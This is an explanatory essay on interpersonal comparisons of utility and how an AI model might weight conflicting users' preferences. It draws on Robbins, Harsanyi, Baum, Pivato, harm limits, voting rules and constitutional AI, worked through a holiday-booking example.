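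According to the instrument, a unit on Bob's scale represents as much satisfaction as a unit on Ann's, so *c* is 1. But it represents three times as much desire as a unit on Ann's, so a designer who compares strength of desire would use a *c* of 3. Bob has had a bad year, and when their scores are equal, he is one unit less satisfied than Ann. Ann is also bringing her dog, which would get 0.4 units more satisfaction from the mountains than from the lake or the city.

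| Decision | Mountains | Lake | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the travellers' satisfaction, with the moral weight *w* at 1 | 1 | **1.3** | 1 |
| Add the strength of their desires instead | 1 | 2.7 | **3** |
| Add the dog's satisfaction to theirs | **1.4** | 1.3 | 1 |
| Look only at the less satisfied traveller | −1 | −0.3 | **0** |
| Halve Bob's weight, since he chose the last two holidays | **1** | 0.95 | 0.5 |

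A designer who thinks people should get what they want books the city, and one who cares how they feel when they arrive books the lake. Both accept that Bob wants the city more than he will enjoy it, but disagree about whether that matters. Even a designer who compares satisfaction may not want to count all of it. If part of Bob's pleasure in the city came from seeing Ann miserable there, the instrument would count that part too.

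Measuring the dog's pleasure doesn't settle whether an animal should have a say in where two people spend their holiday. Measurement also doesn't settle whether to maximise the total or protect whoever is worse off. Switching the holiday from the lake to the city means Ann loses 0.6 units and Bob gains 0.3. Someone who adds will object that the total falls, and someone who puts the worst off first will reply that nobody experiences the total. A compromise would give extra weight to gains for whoever is worse off, but someone would still have to choose how much.

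### The argument and its premises

The normativity reading holds that facts alone can't settle such questions. One can set out the argument for it like this:

1. The measurements are facts about what people and animals feel and want.
2. Facts of this kind don't imply how anyone ought to trade one individual's gain against another's loss, unless one adds an ethical premise.
3. To justify a booking that helps one traveller at the other's expense, one has to justify such a trade.
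4. So anyone who wants to justify the booking needs an ethical premise as well as the measurements.

Davis questions premise 1 by arguing that some descriptions have a standard built into them. If Smith is an airline pilot, it follows that Smith ought not to crash the plane, barring unusual circumstances, because that is part of what being a pilot means. Davis thinks interpersonal comparisons are similar because people make them only to find transfers that increase total utility. So if a transfer would add more to Jones's utility than it takes from Smith's, we may infer that it ought to happen.

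But people make comparisons for other purposes too. A shop might compare how much two customers want a coat so that it can charge the keener one a higher price, without aiming to increase the total. If "comparison" were defined to include the recommendation, a designer who rejected the recommendation would just use another word for what the instrument measures.

Real instruments are imperfect, which raises a better doubt about premise 1. Scarantino describes the philosopher Carl Hempel's argument that evidence rarely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough by considering how bad each possible mistake would be. Scarantino also reports the philosopher Heather Douglas's study of research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Groups of pathologists interpreted the same data on rats' liver cancers differently in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and Douglas linked this to their views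 on regulation. An engineer deciding whether weak evidence justifies raising *c* from 1 to 1.5 has a similar problem, since one mistake would shortchange Ann and the other would shortchange Bob. With imperfect instruments, ethical judgment therefore affects the estimate of *c* as well as the choice of *w*. This makes the two harder to separate, but it doesn't remove the need for ethical premises.

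Premise 2 applies David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. In 1933, the economist Ralph Souter objected that formal logic is a science and yet tells us how we ought to reason. He suggested that economists could take a goal from ethics, such as the greatest net satisfaction, and study scientifically how to reach it. They can, but adopting the goal adds an ethical premise. Premise 2 also allows that there are moral truths. Perhaps Ann's satisfaction and Bob's do count equally, but an instrument that measures satisfaction doesn't detect this.

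As for premise 3, a company might not care about justification and could set *w* to whatever value sold the most subscriptions. The measurements still wouldn't have determined *w*, and Ann could fairly ask why the company's revenue should decide where she goes on holiday.

The argument therefore succeeds, but Robbins wanted a stronger conclusion, that economists should keep their science separate from ethics. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds two arguments for the separation in Robbins's essay. One is Hume's principle, and the other is Max Weber's view that a science can advise people on means while staying neutral about ends. Mongin dismisses both as essentially unrelated to a conclusion that strong. That seems right. If a booking needs an ethical premise, somebody should examine the premise, and Hume's principle doesn't prevent the person who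 took the measurements from doing so. Robbins didn't want economists to keep quiet about ethics. Scarantino recounts that he compared them to botanists, who may have views on the layout of gardens although botany isn't aesthetics.

### Whether Robbins ran two steps together

Robbins called interpersonal comparisons of utility normative. One reply is that comparing people's utilities is descriptive, and only deciding how much weight to give each person requires an ethical judgment. Harsanyi took this view in 1955, calling comparisons "factual propositions based on certain principles of inductive logic" (quoted in Davis).

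Robbins sometimes separated the two steps, as when he denied that a measured increase in total satisfaction would show what anyone ought to do. But he also wrote as though comparing people's satisfaction were itself an ethical judgment. Scarantino thinks this led Kaldor and Hicks to assume, wrongly, that their compensation test was free of value judgments because it avoided interpersonal comparisons.

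Robbins argued that comparison is conventional because people have made very different assumptions about each other's capacities at different times and places. This is poor evidence, since people have also made very different assumptions about the age of the earth, which is a matter of fact. If the instrument existed, people could check their assumptions about satisfaction too.

So the reply is correct about satisfaction. Comparing Ann's satisfaction with Bob's is a factual question, however difficult, and a designer shouldn't present a guess about *c* as a moral position. But this doesn't count against the numbered argument, which treats *c* as a fact and whose conclusion is only that a designer also needs something else.

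The reply is also less convincing when the quantity being compared is well-being. Suppose Bob is contented and does very little, while Ann is anxious and does work she is proud of. Two observers could have every measurement of how Ann and Bob feel and what they want, and still disagree about who has the better life because they disagree about what makes a life good. That disagreement would affect *c*, so a designer who compares well-being can't leave all the ethics to *w*.

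### What impartiality requires

A natural way to avoid choosing *w* is to argue that an impartial assistant must set it to 1. Such an assistant would make the same booking if Ann and Bob swapped names and nothing else about them changed, so it can't give a unit of satisfaction more weight just because it is Bob's.

Giving everyone's satisfaction equal weight is an ethical premise. An assistant that favours whoever pays the subscription can do so without misjudging anyone's satisfaction. Most people would rightly call this unfair to Bob, who doesn't pay, but no measurement could show that it is unfair.

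Impartiality also isn't enough to justify a *w* of 1. A rule can avoid naming anyone and still double the weight of people who have had no holiday for three years, or favour children or people in pain. To exclude such rules, a designer has to add that nothing about a person matters except the amount of satisfaction, which is much more controversial than saying that names don't matter.

Impartiality also doesn't specify what people should have equal amounts of. Suppose the instrument had given a *c* of 3 for satisfaction. If one designer gave equal weight to equal satisfaction, the effective weight *k* would be 3, and the assistant would book the city. If another gave equal weight to each person's full range from worst to best, *k* would be 1, and the assistant would book the lake. Both designers could say they had treated Ann and Bob as equals.

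Harsanyi proposed a test of impartiality in which an observer has an equal chance of being either traveller and chooses on that basis. According to Davis, this lets the observer's own attitude to risk influence the result, and Harsanyi has to defend the method as fair, which is an ethical defense. In the original measurements, *c* is 1 and Bob is one unit less satisfied than Ann at equal scores. The lake then gives the observer an even chance of a satisfaction level of 0.6, as Ann, or −0.3, as Bob, and the city gives a level of 0 either way. Two impartial observers with these same measurements can choose differently. One who judges by the average chooses the lake, while one who minds losing 0.3 more than they would welcome gaining 0.6 chooses the city.

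Robbins thought that we agree to assume, for the purposes of public finance, that people get equal satisfaction from equal incomes in similar circumstances, though nobody can prove it. In his essay, he compared this with the law's assumption that people are equally responsible for what they do. Mises Wire reports that in 1938 he added that political calculations which don't treat people as if they were equal are mostly "morally revolting".

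The phrase *as if* is important. Equal capacity for satisfaction sounds like a claim about *c*, which the perfect instrument could refute. Suppose the instrument showed that Robbins's imagined visitor was right, and that his caste does get ten times as much satisfaction as another from the same income. Anyone who had accepted equality as a factual estimate would have to give it up, and if they gave equal weight to equal satisfaction, they would have to favour the visitor's caste. Someone who had accepted it as an ethical rule could still treat the two castes alike, with a *k* of 1 for each unit of income. Since *c* would now be 10 for the visitor's caste, this would mean setting its *w* to a tenth. Robbins's remark about moral revulsion suggests that he would have done the same, in which case his postulate is about *k*.

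*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay from the Austrian school of economics, objects that Robbins lets economists bring back comparisons by making one ethical assertion. It also doubts that "equal capacity for satisfaction" makes much sense. The phrase makes sense if there are facts about *c*, but it is odd to assert it on ethical grounds, because thinking that people ought to count equally is no reason to believe that they enjoy things equally. Robbins could have avoided the problem by stating the rule as one about how to treat people.

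### Setting the ratio by agreement

In their 2020 book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, the cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms propose that people talk until they agree on a ratio for converting one person's units of pleasure into another's. Browning and Veit (2021) review the book in detail in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* Narens and Skyrms think there is no truth about how these units compare, and that people who believe there is one have drifted into a convention and mistaken it for a fact. They want people to choose the convention openly. People could then measure how much pleasure each person gets from something, convert the amounts and add them.

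Narens and Skyrms accept that several agreements may be stable and that none is truer than the others. The agreement people reach depends on their intentions, including how much they wish each other well or want to exploit each other. Interpersonal comparisons then have "a moral status rather than a factual one".

An agreed multiplier is therefore a value of *k*, and the theory supports the normativity argument instead of answering it. Suppose Ann can afford to travel alone and Bob can't. She can refuse every multiplier above a half, and Bob may accept a half because he prefers the mountains to no holiday. The agreement would be stable, but few people would consider it a good way to decide how much Bob matters. To say what is wrong with it, we need a standard for judging agreements, and that standard can't be another agreement reached on the same terms.

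Narens and Skyrms also suggest multiplying people's pleasures together, which removes the need for multipliers. They first find each person's zero point, the intensity at which prolonging an experience makes it neither better nor worse. As with the Nash product, the size of each person's units then doesn't affect which option wins. But the method works only when all the options are pleasant or all are unpleasant. Narens and Skyrms see no obvious way to combine a group's pleasures with its pains, so the method couldn't help an assistant whose users would enjoy one destination and suffer at another. It also can't compare groups with different members, and choosing to multiply instead of add is another value choice.

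Browning and Veit mainly object that it is premature to deny that there are facts about whose pleasure is greater. They find it hard to make sense of the claim that, regardless of what anyone can measure, there is no truth about the relative intensity of two experiences. They suggest that humans' shared anatomy and evolutionary history could be a basis for such facts. They also think the book's treatment of attempts by neuroscientists and animal welfare researchers to measure pleasure is too brief. I find this persuasive about pleasure, for the same reasons that shared biology counts as evidence about *c*. If Browning and Veit are right, Ann and Bob could agree on a *k* of 1 and later discover that *c* is 2. They would learn that they had been giving Bob's pleasure half the weight of Ann's, and they would still have to decide whether to change that.

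### Learning the weights from people

An AI developer would most naturally reply that the assistant can learn *w* the way it learns everything else. It could ask people how they would settle conflicts like Ann and Bob's, as researchers asked impartial spectators about income and pleasure, and adopt the weights that best fit their answers.

This would work very well if everyone gave the same answer, but problems arise when people's judgments differ. Even if they all agreed, the assistant would still need the premise that it should follow their judgments, because the fact that people hold them doesn't establish that it should. Few people would object to that premise in this case.

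Suppose three judges have seen the instrument's measurements and accept that *c* is 1, so any remaining disagreement is about *w*. They think a unit of Bob's satisfaction should count for 0.5, 1 and 6 times as much as a unit of Ann's. (The third judge may have been very moved by Bob's bad year.) Since *c* is 1, these numbers are also their values of *k*. The first judge would book the mountains, the second the lake and the third the city. The assistant has to turn their answers into one number:

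| Method | *k* | Booking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Bob's weight relative to Ann's | 2.5 | City |
| Median | 1 | Lake |
| Mean of Ann's weight relative to Bob's, then inverted | 0.95 | Lake |
| Mean share, if each judge divides 100 points between Ann and Bob | 1.29 | Lake |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) | 1.44 | Lake |

The same judgments of relative weight can give different averages depending on how the question is worded. If the question is how much Bob counts relative to Ann, the judgments are 0.5, 1 and 6, with a mean of 2.5. If it is how much Ann counts relative to Bob, the same judgments become 2, 1 and 1/6. Their mean is about 1.06, so Bob counts for about 0.95 times as much as Ann. The wording therefore determines whether the assistant books the city or the lake.

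The wording also determines which judge gains by exaggerating. If the assistant averages Bob's relative weight, the third judge can make it choose the city by naming any number above 5, and the first judge can't prevent this even by giving Bob a weight of zero. If it averages Ann's relative weight, the first judge can make it choose the mountains by naming any number below about 0.24.

A designer might sensibly insist on a method that gives the same answer whichever way round we ask the question, which rules out both of those means. The median and the geometric mean both meet this requirement, but they can disagree. If the third judge had said 20 instead of 6, the geometric mean would be 2.15 and the assistant would book the city, but using the median it would still book the lake. To choose between them, we have to decide whether one person's extreme view should be able to change the result,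 which is an ethical question about how to treat the judges.

The assistant could ask the judges to decide that too. The third judge wants the method that leads to the city. The other two prefer the lake to the city, so they would outvote the third. But the third judge might object to counting votes equally, claiming to care far more than the others do. To assess that objection, the assistant would need to compare the strength of the judges' convictions, which is another interpersonal comparison. Davis attributes a form of this difficulty to Pattanaik (1968) and Sen (1970), who noted that if ethical observers rank societies differently, combining their rankings brings back Arrow's problem.

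Every further round of questions needs its own rule for combining the answers. Looking for a rule that would choose itself doesn't help, because conflicting rules can each do this. A majority might vote for majority rule, and a dictator asked to name the best decision-maker might name himself. In practice, the questions stop when people accept a procedure or when every method anyone takes seriously leads to the same booking. Either is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that the weights came from the data alone.

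A designer who relies on conscience instead of the judges may get the same conflicting averages. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values or uncertain judgments, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. They note that work on aligning AI with human values often relies on social aggregation without saying so. Suppose the designer is equally unsure whether *w* should be 0.5, 1 or 6. Averaging Bob's weight relative to Ann's gives 2.5, while averaging Ann's weight relative to Bob's and converting back gives 0.95. These are the same results as for the three judges, although only one person is now involved.

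### Who may choose

The argument so far shows that someone has to make a value choice, but not that it has to be the designer. The designer could let Ann and Bob set the weights, follow a law passed by a legislature, or use a procedure such as a vote. But someone still has to choose among these options, and that choice affects the result.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what a designer can't delegate to the AI. Baum discusses proposals for an AI to follow society's combined ethical views, and argues that there is no single combined view for it to discover, because the result depends on standing (whose views the AI includes), measurement (how it finds out what they are) and aggregation (how it combines them). Designers must settle these matters at the start, because even a process that can reconsider them has to begin with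 some answer. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote through a process in which only men could vote.

Self-driving cars show how much standing can matter. Baum cites a study in which the energy a self-driving car used per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. If a car learns how fast to drive only from its occupants, the people who breathe its exhaust or live with its effect on the climate have no standing. Future generations can't answer a survey, so somebody would have to choose who speaks for them.

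How to measure preferences is just as open a question. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watches her drive will learn that she values speed, and one that asks her how people should drive will learn that she values saving energy. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some case for saying that either one finds her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future relative to the present. Estimates of the annual rate at which people discount future gains and losses ran from −6%, where the future matters more than the present, to infinity, where it doesn't matter at all. They varied partly because the researchers used different procedures.

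In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought more carefully and had developed further together. He suggested that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Baum points out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's views. The comparison is especially difficult when people refuse to trade a value against anything else. If one person thinks that polluting heavily is always wrong, and another thinks that restricting how people drive is always wrong, an AI may find infinitely strong views on both sides. It could cap the strength it assigns to any view, but that would misrepresent what both people believe.

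The designers would also have to decide how the AI should improve people's views. It could model each person thinking alone or everyone deliberating together, for a short time or a long one. Baum doubts that more reflection always helps, giving the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children.

Baum concludes that designers can't abstain from ethics by handing it to society. Consulting people can still reduce how much designers impose their own views, which gives some support to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. I think Baum is right but makes designers sound more powerful than they need to be. A designer who chooses a legislature to set *k* isn't choosing *k*, and may have no idea what the legislature will decide. A law could also make the legislature responsible for the weights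 whether or not the designer agreed. And a flawed beginning doesn't discredit everything that follows from it. Men decided that women could vote, but that doesn't invalidate the laws passed since.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) addresses who would have the authority to decide. It rejects the goal of satisfying everyone's combined preferences and proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant. All the relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper also suggests asking people directly for ethical judgments and principles, including principles that favour equality or the worse off, instead of treating every preference as a vote.

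Asking for principles seems better than inferring them from preferences, because Bob's wish to go to the city isn't a judgment that he deserves to go. If the stakeholders agree, nobody has to average their views, but somebody must still decide which stakeholders are relevant, which is the question of standing again. Requiring everyone to agree also gives the most power to whoever would lose least if the talks failed, like Ann when she could afford to travel alone. Many systems with different standards would reduce conflicts, since people could use the ones that suit them, but people who share a holiday or a climate would still have to settle their conflicts.

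Delegating the choice to an AI also gives people a reason to influence what the AI learns. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how someone could do this by changing society's values. In the most extreme cases, people might try to alter who belongs to society, through policies on birth rates or even genocide. Baum proposes ethical work to distinguish good influences from bad ones, and governance to apply the conclusions.

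Bob could manipulate the panel of three judges by much milder means. If he added a friend who also thought that *k* should be 6, the median would rise from 1 to 3.5 and the assistant would book the city. Bob might find it easier to persuade the assistant's designer to appoint the friend than to persuade any of the judges that he deserves more.

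## Setting and testing the weights in a working system

A designer will never have an exact value for the conversion rate *c*, or a moral weight *w* that everybody accepts. Often this doesn't matter, because the assistant would make the same booking at every value anyone takes seriously. To find out, the designer can work in this order:

1. Name the quantity to compare, and list everyone who counts.
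2. Estimate a range for *c*, allowing for errors that the signals may share.
3. State a range for *w*, and record who set it and why.
4. Multiply the two ranges to get a range for the effective weight *k*, and find the best option at each value in it.
5. If the same option is best throughout, choose it.
6. If not, discard the options that lose throughout, and pass the rest to a procedure that the people affected accepted beforehand.

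### Varying *k* for the holiday

Suppose the designer compares satisfaction and counts only Ann and Bob. Evidence from their words, faces and heart rates puts *c* between 0.8 and 1.5. Ann and Bob agree that his bad year may entitle him to a little extra weight, but not on how much, so *w* runs from 1 to 1.2. That means *k* is between 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The lake wins whenever *k* is between 4/7 and 2, so the assistant can book it without knowing whether Bob gains more than Ann.

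Suppose Bob then persuades Ann that a *w* of 1.5 is also reasonable. The highest *k* rises to 2.25, and the city becomes a possible winner.

| *k* | Mountains | Lake | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | **1.16** | 0.80 |
| 1.8 | 1 | **1.86** | 1.80 |
| 2.25 | 1 | 2.175 | **2.25** |

The mountains lose to the lake at every *k* in the range, so the designer can drop them. The city wins only if *k* is above 2, which requires both *c* and *w* to be above 4/3, since neither can be more than 1.5. Evidence that *c* is below 4/3, or an agreement that *w* is, would therefore settle the booking for the lake. Whether *c* could be as low as 0.8 doesn't affect the choice, so the designer need not investigate it.

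The lake wins over 83% of the range, but that isn't the chance that the lake is the right choice, because a range isn't a probability distribution. The percentage also depends on how we describe the range. If we use Ann's weight relative to Bob's, the same range runs from 0.44 to 1.25, and the lake wins over 93% of it.

The size of the possible mistake is more informative. If *k* is really 2.25, booking the lake loses 0.075 of Ann's units compared with the city, while if *k* is really 0.8, booking the city loses 0.36 compared with the lake. A designer who wants to keep the worst mistake small will book the lake. That policy is sensible, but it is another value choice, and Ann and Bob should know about it before they see the numbers.

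### What a rough comparison can rank

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes: full comparability of people's welfare and none at all. Many ordinary judgments need something in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains that Sen's method allows a set of weights and ranks one option above another only when it comes out ahead under every weight in the set. If the set contains every positive weight *k*, the method can rank two options only when nobody's interests conflict. If it contains a single *k*, the method ranks all options. Narrowing the set therefore adds rankings without reversing any.

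For two people, only the ends of the range matter, as Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows. In our terms:

- A change that helps Bob and hurts Ann is an improvement if the *lowest* *k* times Bob's gain is at least Ann's loss.
- A change that helps Ann and hurts Bob is an improvement if Ann's gain is at least the *highest* *k* times Bob's loss.

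With the wider range, from 0.8 to 2.25, moving from the mountains to the lake is an improvement. Bob gains 0.7 and Ann loses 0.4, and even at the lowest weight Bob's gain counts as 0.56. Moving from the city to the lake gives Ann 0.6 and costs Bob 0.3, but at the highest weight Bob's loss counts as 0.675, so the move doesn't pass. The reverse move doesn't pass either, so the lake and the city remain unranked. When no option comes out on top, Pivato recommends keeping the set of options that nothing else beats.

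A designer has to be careful with that set when lotteries aren't available. Suppose Ann had scored the lake 0.3 and Bob 0.4, and *k* could be anything from 0.4 to 2. The lake would beat the mountains only when *k* is above 1.75, and the city only when *k* is below 0.5. Neither rival beats the lake across the whole range, but the lake is never the best of the three. The procedure therefore finds the best option at each *k* instead of comparing options in pairs.

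There is a theoretical reason, beyond caution, to act where every weight agrees. Pivato considered rankings of risky policies that treat people anonymously, place any change that is better for everyone above the status quo, and meet a basic condition of expected utility theory. Under some technical assumptions, any such ranking must include every verdict on which all the permitted comparisons agree. Because anonymity fixes *w* at 1, this theorem is about uncertainty over *c*. A designer who also varies *w* is treating a moral disagreement like missing evidence. That seems fair as long as somebody would defend each value in the range, but measurement can't be expected to narrow that range.

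We might get a rough value of *c* from everyday comparisons. Pivato points out that people routinely compare different states of mind, such as when they remember enjoying the piano less as teenagers or decide whether an education would make them happier. Perhaps people can judge those who are psychologically close to them fairly accurately, and we could link such judgments into a chain from Ann to Bob, but the errors would multiply. If each of ten links were off by 10% in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 2.6, enough to move a *c* of 1 out of the range in which the lake wins.

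### When errors cancel in a large population

An AI developer with a million users can't estimate a separate conversion rate *c* for each of them, and may not have to. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, treats each person's conversion rate as a random number with an average of 1. The developer ignores the differences between these rates and adds people's utilities as observed. If the rates are independent, overestimates for some people tend to cancel underestimates for others.

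Pivato proves that the chosen option will probably be close to the best one if the population is at least

8 × (*M*² × *V*<sub>*c*</sub> + *V*<sub>*e*</sub>) / (*p* × *d*²).

Here *M*² is an upper limit on the average squared utility of any option, *V*<sub>*c*</sub> is the variance of the conversion rates, and *V*<sub>*e*</sub> is the variance of the errors in measuring people's own utilities. The designer tolerates a shortfall of *d* in average utility and a probability *p* of exceeding it. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, *M* is 5, *V*<sub>*c*</sub> is 1 and *V*<sub>*e*</sub> is 5. With 600,000 people, there is a 99% chance that the result is within 0.2 (about 1.1% of the range of utilities) of the best possible average. The 0-to-1 rule works well in large populations for the same reason, provided that the intensities it removes are independent in this way.

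The weak point is the assumption that everyone's expected conversion rate is 1. Pivato says this assumption loses no generality, because we can rescale the utilities of anyone whose expected rate is different. But a designer must know that rate to do the rescaling.

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by one unit on their own scales, and 40% prefer B by one unit. A leads by an average of 0.2. If the rates for converting users' scales to a common scale vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the error in that average is typically about 0.1 with a hundred users and 0.001 with a million. But if the average rate is 1.6 for B's supporters and 1 for A's, A's true average lead is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.6 = −0.04, so B is better. Adding another million users would make the designer more confident in A without correcting the mistake.

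This happens whenever the people on one side tend to have more at stake than their scores suggest, like the students who need Pell Grants. Still, a large population makes the designer's task easier, because the designer needs to compare only the average supporter of A with the average supporter of B, not every pair of users. Evidence about groups is also easier to get. In this example, A remains the right choice unless B's supporters have an average rate above 1.5.

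### Explicit weights and harm limits

To weight people's preferences in a language model, a developer has to separate learning those preferences from deciding how to combine them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes one way to do this. The developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, simulates the ratings of a representative sample of the people affected, and combines the ratings by a stated formula. An auditor can then read the formula, although the ratings still need a common scale.

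Wojtowicz and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate the consequences for each person. They assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For each choice between two answers, they subtract one half from the model's probability of giving the first answer, then multiply the result by the first answer's features minus the second's. The average of these products over all the choices the model will face is its *impact vector*. To get a person's welfare, they multiply the impact on each feature by how much the person values that feature, and add up the results. A person with zero welfare does as well as if the model had tossed a coin each time.

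Suppose half of a model's choices are between a detailed answer and a brief one, and half are between a cautious answer and a blunt one. Ann values detail at 3 and caution at 1. Bob values detail at −2 and caution at 0.5. We assume their units are comparable. If the model is always detailed and always cautious, its impact is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 on each feature. Ann's welfare is then 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1, and Bob's is −2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.375. No other behaviour gives a higher total, but Bob would be better off if the model made each choice by coin toss, because his welfare would then be 0.

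The developer could add a harm limit that nobody's welfare may fall below zero:

| | Gives the detailed answer | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm limit | 100% | 1 | −0.375 | 0.625 |
| Nobody below zero | 62.5% | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a harm limit has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever it protects. In this case the limit raises *k* from 1 to 1.5, the value at which Ann's gain from detail balances Bob's loss. An auditor should ask what weights the limit implies, even if the developer describes the system as giving everyone equal weight subject to a safety limit.

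Some harm limits don't require interpersonal comparisons, so even someone who thinks those comparisons are meaningless can set them. One is a rule that nobody's welfare may fall below zero, because whether Bob's welfare is below zero doesn't depend on the size of his units. Another is a rule that nobody may lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. A rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible does require interpersonal comparisons, because it compares different people's levels of welfare. With any of these limits in place, the developer still needs weights to choose among the behaviours it permits.

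Wojtowicz and colleagues tried harm limits on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without a limit, some of these people did worse than they would have with coin tosses, both when the model maximised total welfare and under ordinary pooled training. The limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people, because that meant giving everyone else answers they liked less.

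### Rules that don't reward exaggeration

Once people know that an assistant adds up the intensities of their preferences, they have a reason to overstate theirs. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6, so the average is 5 if everyone is honest. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to the rating they want, by reporting 0. This would not work if the system used the median, which is 6 either way.

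Pooled training has a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when annotators' choices are noisy, each annotator can gain by exaggerating how much they care, however much they already exaggerate. Compared with choosing at random, an annotator who honestly picks an answer 73% of the time moves the pooled rate by 23 points times their share of the comparisons. By picking it every time, they can move the rate by 50 points times their share, which more than doubles their influence. An auditor who looked only at the data could not distinguish this exaggeration from a strong preference.

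One remedy is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model faces, counting only which answer each person prefers. People gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer, because the vote doesn't record strength. The voting rule must never make an answer less likely to win when it gains a supporter.

Another remedy is a random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying, since a lie matters only if the liar is picked, and then it gets them a worse result. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer doesn't have to hold a lottery each time, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as one likes, by varying its answers in the right proportions.

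These rules protect against exaggeration by ignoring real differences in intensity. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the cost of an equal-chance random dictatorship on four sets of human choices:

| What people chose between | Welfare lost, compared with the highest total | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 83% |
| Language models' answers | 26.0% | 80% |
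| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76% |
| Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory it can approach 100%, for example when a small group cares a great deal about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, but none of the four datasets was like that.

In the kidney data, the "welfare" behind these percentages is that of the people who judged between patients, not that of the patients. The researchers also measured each person's utilities in units of that person's own response noise, so the most consistent respondents count most towards the highest total. If equal noise doesn't mean equal welfare, the true losses could be larger or smaller.

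Random dictatorship is a bad choice for Ann and Bob however their scores are scaled. It would book the mountains half the time and the city half the time, giving each an expected score of 0.5. The lake gives Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.7, so both would prefer it to the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship respects unanimity, but only in the sense that if everyone has exactly the same preferences, everyone gets what they want.

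### Equal votes and equal welfare

A vote determines how much each person's gain counts, even though nobody has to make an interpersonal comparison by estimating *c*. It gives people equal influence rather than giving equal weight to equal gains. If, in comparable units, one person would gain 5 from B and another would gain 1 from A, their votes cancel out. Each of the first person's units then has a fifth of the influence of each of the second person's, so *k* is 0.2.

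Giving everyone an equal vote may be a good choice, though equal influence is still an ethical standard. Someone who thinks there are no facts about whose gain is larger can't object that the vote gets those facts wrong. Even someone who believes in such facts may prefer equal votes to a system that rewards whoever complains loudest.

Equal votes sometimes also produce the greatest total welfare. Pivato explains that with two options, a majority vote depends on the median difference in utility between them, while the total depends on the mean. The majority chooses the option with the higher total if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. In the population where 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5, the mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so this condition fails, and the majority chooses the option with the lower total. Pivato also criticises models of elections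 in which candidates end up maximising total utility. These models assume that everyone's utility affects their vote in the same way, which is an unstated interpersonal comparison.

With three or more options, people must also agree on a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
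| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, by 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, starts from the majority's choice in each pair. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so this method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and elects B. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* concludes that choosing a method is itself a value judgment.

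A designer can simplify the final procedure by using it only to settle what the earlier steps left open. In the holiday example, a panel only needs to decide whether *k* is above 2, not agree on its exact value. The three judges who accepted a *c* of 1 and set *w* at 0.5, 1 and 6 would say no by two votes to one. Asking them instead whether Ann should count for less than half as much as Bob gives the same result, whereas averaging their numbers gave different bookings depending on which way round the question was put. The third judge also gains nothing by exaggerating, since they have one vote whether they say 6 or 600.

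### Written principles and public input

Developers can also publish principles for a model to follow. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model revises its own answers to fit principles from the list. Another model then compares pairs of answers using some of the principles, and developers train the reward model on its probability of choosing each answer. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers as saying they chose the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

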